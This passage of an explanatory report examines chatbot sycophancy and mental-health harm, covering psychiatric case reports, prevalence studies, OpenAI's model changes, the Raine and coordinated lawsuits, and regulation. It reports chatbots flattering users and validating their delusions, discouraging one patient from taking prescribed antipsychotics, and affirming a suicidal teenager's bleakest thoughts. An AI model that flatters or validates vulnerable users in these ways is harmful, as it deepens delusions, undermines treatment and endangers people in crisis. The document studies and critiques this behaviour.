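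*"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. It warned her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital. Pierre and colleagues think the chatbot helped form her delusions, though she was also taking a prescription stimulant, had a history of depression and described herself as prone to magical thinking.

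Three months later she had a second episode, after stopping her antipsychotic, restarting the stimulant and losing sleep again. By then ChatGPT was running on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the delusions returned largely without its encouragement. Given this, Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbot's role may have been coincidental, and that some of the press coverage may amount to a moral panic.

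*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs a likelier cause than the chatbot. But GPT-4o told him that he might be "a prototype for what's next", played down the possibility that he was manic and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed. He cited the chatbot's advice when he refused the medication in the emergency department. Flattery can therefore do harm by discouraging a patient from accepting treatment, even if it had no part in starting the illness.

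*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a case with fewer competing explanations. The patient, a student in his twenties, had no personal or family history of mental illness and did not use drugs. He began using ChatGPT for his master's thesis and moved on to personal questions. Over eight weeks of intense use, he became convinced that he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from American tariffs, and ChatGPT consistently reinforced the belief. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time. The illness may still have led to the heavy use, since people in a manic episode sleep little and pursue ideas for hours, and a chatbot is always available.

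It is also hard to separate the effects of flattery from those of long use. Brooks and several of the patients lost sleep, which can help bring on mania, and a chatbot that never flattered anyone could still keep people up late. OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and on average those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This correlation may arise because lonely or unwell people use ChatGPT more.

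Clinicians also disagree about whether these cases represent a new disorder. Brooks's therapist did not think he had been psychotic, but the Stanford psychiatrist Nina Vasan read hundreds of pages of his chat and saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She thought his cannabis use was significant, which he disputes. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* reports that Hamilton Morrin, a co-author of the psilocybin case report, reviewed other reports and found clear delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thought seen in illnesses such as schizophrenia. In the same article, the computer scientist Stevie Chancellor said that AI can set off a downward spiral but does not create the biological conditions for delusions. The press describes such cases as "AI psychosis", which is not a psychiatric diagnosis.

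Some clinical papers also blame the companies' motives. Pierre and colleagues write that chatbots tend to be sycophantic because they are "designed to be engaging", and researchers whose work was covered by Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) blamed a "design to maximize engagement and validation". These papers repeat the claim that companies' incentives cause sycophancy, but they don't test it.

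### How common the problem is

Aarhus University's *New research* describes how Østergaard's group looked for cases in the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. They searched clinical notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for mentions of chatbots and found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them. Delusions were the most common problem, seen in 11 patients. Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance for company or to learn about their condition. Staff had not routinely asked about chatbots, so the study probably missed cases.

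In a larger American study from October 2026, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In 28 of them (0.013%), chatbot use appeared to have worsened a psychosis. For 17 of the 28 it was a first psychotic episode, but most had received psychiatric treatment before. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and brought on new symptoms in previously healthy people in only three.

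Of the 28 cases, 24 date from after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues note that the model was known to be sycophantic but say that their study design can't establish causation. Chatbot use was also growing quickly, and doctors had begun to hear about such cases and so were probably more likely to record them.

OpenAI has the widest view of ChatGPT use, and published its estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The table converts those estimates into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. The last two columns compare the October 2025 version of GPT-5 with older models on deliberately difficult conversations.

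| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Automated safety score, August to October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% | 50% to 97% |

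These are estimates of how many people show such signs, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts were common long before chatbots, and some people who have them will use one. OpenAI adds that when a condition is this rare, even an accurate detector flags many people who don't have it. Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's figures, but they counted, over more than three years, patients whose chatbot use seemed to worsen a psychosis, while OpenAI counted anyone showing signs of psychosis in a given week.

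In a passage that Santa Clara University quotes, Adler warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

### Changes to the models and users' protests

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 and described the new model as less sycophantic. The table suggests the first version of GPT-5 still handled possible psychosis poorly, scoring 27%, and that most of the improvement came with the October update. Vasan's lab at Stanford, working with Common Sense Media, also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation, as Brooks's delusion did.

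Many users disliked the change because they found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within days Altman restored GPT-4o for paying customers. This is good evidence for the most cautious form of the incentive account, that companies have little reason to remove something users enjoy. But people also valued GPT-4o's warmth and its help with creative work, which are not the same as flattery.

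In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competitive pressure. According to employees who saw the message, he wrote that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This is the closest the Times investigation comes to showing that a safety improvement conflicted with a growth target. The reported message contains no request for more flattery, but staff who had to meet that target had a reason to make the chatbot more ingratiating.

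OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that newer models offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put the number of remaining users at about 100,000. Some tried to recreate the model through the API, and the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". OpenAI gave up very little use by removing the model at that point, so the retirement is weak evidence that the company puts safety ahead of engagement.

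Other companies have published less specifically about delusions. After the Brooks case, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, said the company was training Claude to treat users' theories critically and to express concern at signs of grandiose thinking. Google pointed the Times to a page warning that chatbots sometimes favour plausible text over accuracy.

The broadest independent test so far came from the research organisation Transluce in August 2026. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026 by companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but they still sometimes responded poorly when the danger was less clear, as in role-play or creative writing about suicide.

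## Lawsuits, company defences and calls for regulation

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August in *Raine v. OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o with features, including flattery, meant to keep people talking, and that this design contributed to their son's death. The case had not reached a verdict by the start of December 2026.

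### What the Raine family alleges

In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC name five features that they say fostered psychological dependency: lasting memory of personal details, human-like expressions of empathy, "heightened sycophancy", a tendency to prolong conversations, and constant availability. They allege that flattery won users' trust, drew out personal disclosures and kept conversations going, and that the memory, which was on by default, helped ChatGPT tailor its replies to Adam. By March 2025 he was using it for nearly four hours a day.

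The lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" as evidence of sycophancy, but it fits the case poorly because OpenAI was describing the update it finished releasing on 25 April, two weeks after Adam died. Altman's remark that more than one recent update had been too flattering helps them a little more. Their best evidence is the chats, in which ChatGPT repeatedly affirmed Adam's bleakest thoughts.

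The family amended the complaint in October 2025 to add an argument about OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. In 2022 the guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI told it instead to let distressed users feel heard, to encourage them to seek support and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 the company moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on risky situations. As Ostrovsky (2025) reports in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, the guidelines still barred the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, called the changes an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement".

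The guidelines show that OpenAI changed its rules, but the passages the lawyers quote do not give engagement as the reason. OpenAI may have thought that a flat refusal would leave a suicidal person without help. The lawyers claim that the 2022 rule required ChatGPT to refuse every conversation about suicidal feelings, but this is debatable because the rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. They also point out that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, but a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have written more under any rules. This part of the case also concerns whether a chatbot should stay in a conversation, which is a separate question from whether it flatters.

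### What the family has to prove

Under California law, a product's design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The Raines argue that GPT-4o fails both tests. The safer alternative they propose is automatic refusals, which OpenAI already used for requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They must also show that the defect was a substantial factor in Adam's death. They do not have to prove that OpenAI was careless for the strict liability claims, though they also claim negligence.

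The failure-to-warn claim depends on whether OpenAI adequately warned of dangers it knew or could have known about when it distributed the product. The lawyers say OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. They also cite a safety test in which GPT-4o scored 100% on single prompts but 73.5% in longer conversations. OpenAI published the lower figure only in August 2025, so the family still has to show what the company knew while Adam was using ChatGPT.

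Neither the design tests nor the duty to warn depends on motive. A jury could find GPT-4o defective even if its flattery was an unintended result of training, so a verdict for the family would not necessarily support the incentive account. Motive matters more for damages. The family's lawyers say the amendment changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the award.

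### OpenAI's answer

In its court response on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that Adam had described having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Booth (2025) reported in the Guardian that OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT, because its terms of use forbid asking for advice about self-harm. Edelson objected that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

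Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make causation harder to prove but do not rule it out, since a substantial factor need not be the only cause. According to the family's own complaint, he told ChatGPT he had been suicidal since he was about 11. Both sides also choose their numbers carefully. The family's lawyers say ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, but some of those mentions could be in the same messages that OpenAI counts as directing him to help.

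OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had quoted his chats selectively, and that the company had filed the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

None of these defences explains why ChatGPT was flattering. OpenAI has addressed that mostly outside court. In August 2025 it said its goal was not to hold people's attention. In October Altman announced a version of ChatGPT with more of what people had liked about GPT-4o. He wrote that it would act like a friend if users wanted that, but "not because we are usage-maxxing". The Raines' lawyers cite the same post as proof that engagement still comes first. The return rates that OpenAI employees described to the New York Times are better evidence of how the company makes such decisions than either side's reading of the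 post.

OpenAI also introduced parental controls in September 2025. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company promised a feature that lets adults name someone to notify if they may need support. Neither measure makes the chatbot less flattering, and the Raines' lawyers object that the parental controls are optional and do not end dangerous conversations.

### The coordinated cases

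Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". The staff objections that the Times reported do not establish this claim, because they concerned the April 2025 update, which came almost a year after GPT-4o's launch.

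One of the plaintiffs is Allan Brooks, the recruiter whose chatbot-reinforced delusion lasted three weeks. His suit may show whether a court will compensate someone for the delusion itself. In December, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued over harm to someone other than the chatbot's user. Her son killed her and then himself, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his paranoid delusions about her, as Fortune (2025) reported.

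Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court coordinated 12 cases on 3 February 2026 (*Order Re*, 2026) as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431, which lets one judge manage their shared evidence and motions. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The lawyers who requested it described ChatGPT's harmful features in almost the same words as the Raine complaint. This repetition shows that the plaintiffs share a theory but adds little independent evidence for it.

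Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the proceeding, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one of the newest suits, Charbel Habib alleges that ChatGPT made "dark philosophical statements" to deepen his 15-year-old son's engagement. His son died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the lawyers can't attribute the final weeks of conversation to that model.

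In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a wrongful death suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Seeborg ruled that the parallel state proceedings would not resolve all the claims. He did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

### Whether product law applies to a chatbot

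Product liability law covers products but not services, and OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service". If the courts agree, the strict liability claims could fail regardless of the evidence on sycophancy, and the families would have to rely on claims such as negligence. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a similar suit against the maker of Character.AI, treated the chatbot as a product because the claims focused on specific design features. That ruling does not bind the California court.

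Free speech is another obstacle for plaintiffs. In a filing quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), Character.AI compared the Garcia suit to dismissed suits over music, films and video games. The judge was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, but did not finally settle the question. Plaintiffs try to avoid the problem by challenging a product's design rather than its words. This is easier with a memory feature or a missing age check than with sycophancy, which users encounter only in what the chatbot writes.

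Some developers also argue that the usual test for a defective design does not fit language models, because nobody can trace a particular reply to a particular piece of programming. OpenAI's record weakens that objection in the case of sycophancy. The company withdrew one version of GPT-4o for being too flattering and later released a model it described as less flattering, which suggests that a safer design was possible. It is less clear whether that design was possible in time to help Adam Raine.

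### The state suits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states use the same outside lawyers and that their complaints share long identical passages. In June, Florida had filed a suit over similar concerns.

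In the October suits, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about the safety of its products, especially to parents. They cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. Their claim that the flattery is deliberate is the boldest form of the incentive account. But a state could presumably win on the main charge by proving that OpenAI's safety claims were false, without proving why its models flatter people.

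Many of the allegations resemble those that states made against Meta over social media, which Meta settled in August. The comparison may help the states explain their case, but they will still need evidence from OpenAI. Some of that evidence could also come out in the private suits, where plaintiffs can demand internal safety tests and product plans.

### What critics want and what the rules require

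In November 2025, the American Psychological Association issued a health advisory warning people not to rely on chatbots and wellness apps in place of professional care, partly because a chatbot that validates everything may reinforce harmful beliefs. The association also asked lawmakers to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and to require protective default settings. Common Sense Media, a US group that advises parents on technology, wants no one under 18 to use companion chatbots.

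Cheng and colleagues want audits of model behaviour before release, a check OpenAI did not require before its April 2025 update. Such audits would help show how sycophantic a model is. The former officials writing for Georgetown Law want A/B test results, which would provide evidence on whether companies profit from sycophancy.

Lawmakers and regulators have concentrated on crises and disclosure, as the table shows.

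| Measure | Status | Crisis response and disclosure | Sycophancy or engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | Refer suicidal users to help; remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human | No limit |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a suicide-prevention protocol; remind minors to take breaks | No limit on flattery |
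| California's AB 1064 | Vetoed in October 2025 | Would have kept children from companion chatbots that could encourage self-harm | Would also have covered those that could put validation above accuracy or a child's safety |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Opened in September 2025 | Asks seven companies how they test for harm to minors | Asks how they make money from engagement |
| State attorneys general's letter | Sent in December 2025; not binding | Asks for procedures to report harmful incidents | Asks for tests and independent audits for "sycophantic and delusional outputs" |
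| China's rules on human-like chatbots | Draft published in December 2025 | A person takes over when a user threatens suicide | Providers may not make addiction a design goal |

A company could comply with both the New York and California laws even if its chatbot agreed with almost everything users said, as long as it responded properly when someone mentioned suicide. Neither law would affect the advice about skipping a sister's wedding. Brooks already knew that ChatGPT was not human, though regular reminders might have interrupted him and given him a chance to stop. An early version of SB 243 would have restricted features that encourage excessive use, such as unpredictable rewards, but legislators removed that provision.

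Of the US measures, AB 1064 and the letter from the attorneys general deal most directly with sycophancy. The letter, sent to 13 companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, also asked them to keep safety decisions separate from revenue goals. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can compel companies to answer its questions, so its inquiry comes closest to the disclosure that the Georgetown writers want. China's draft would ban companies from making addiction a design goal, but the ban would not necessarily cover a company whose chatbot became flattering by accident.

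### Objections to regulating sycophancy

A law limiting how far a chatbot may agree with its users would regulate what the chatbot writes, so in the United States it would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Requiring companies to test their models and publish the results would interfere less with speech, though companies can challenge compelled disclosures too.

Regulators would also have to decide how much agreement is too much, which even the ELEPHANT benchmark does not settle. They would need to test the product people use, since Klem and Peters found that a company's product can be more or less sycophantic than its API.

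Strict rules could also take away support that people value. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, he said its broad restrictions might lead to a total ban on minors using such products. Some patients in the Danish study seemed to use chatbots constructively. The automatic refusals that the Raines want could protect some people in crisis but cut off others who have nobody else to talk to. This objection is weaker against limits on sycophancy, because a chatbot can comfort someone without telling them they are right. But Cheng and colleagues found that it is hard to make models less validating only where appropriate, so a company under legal pressure might remove some of the comfort as well.
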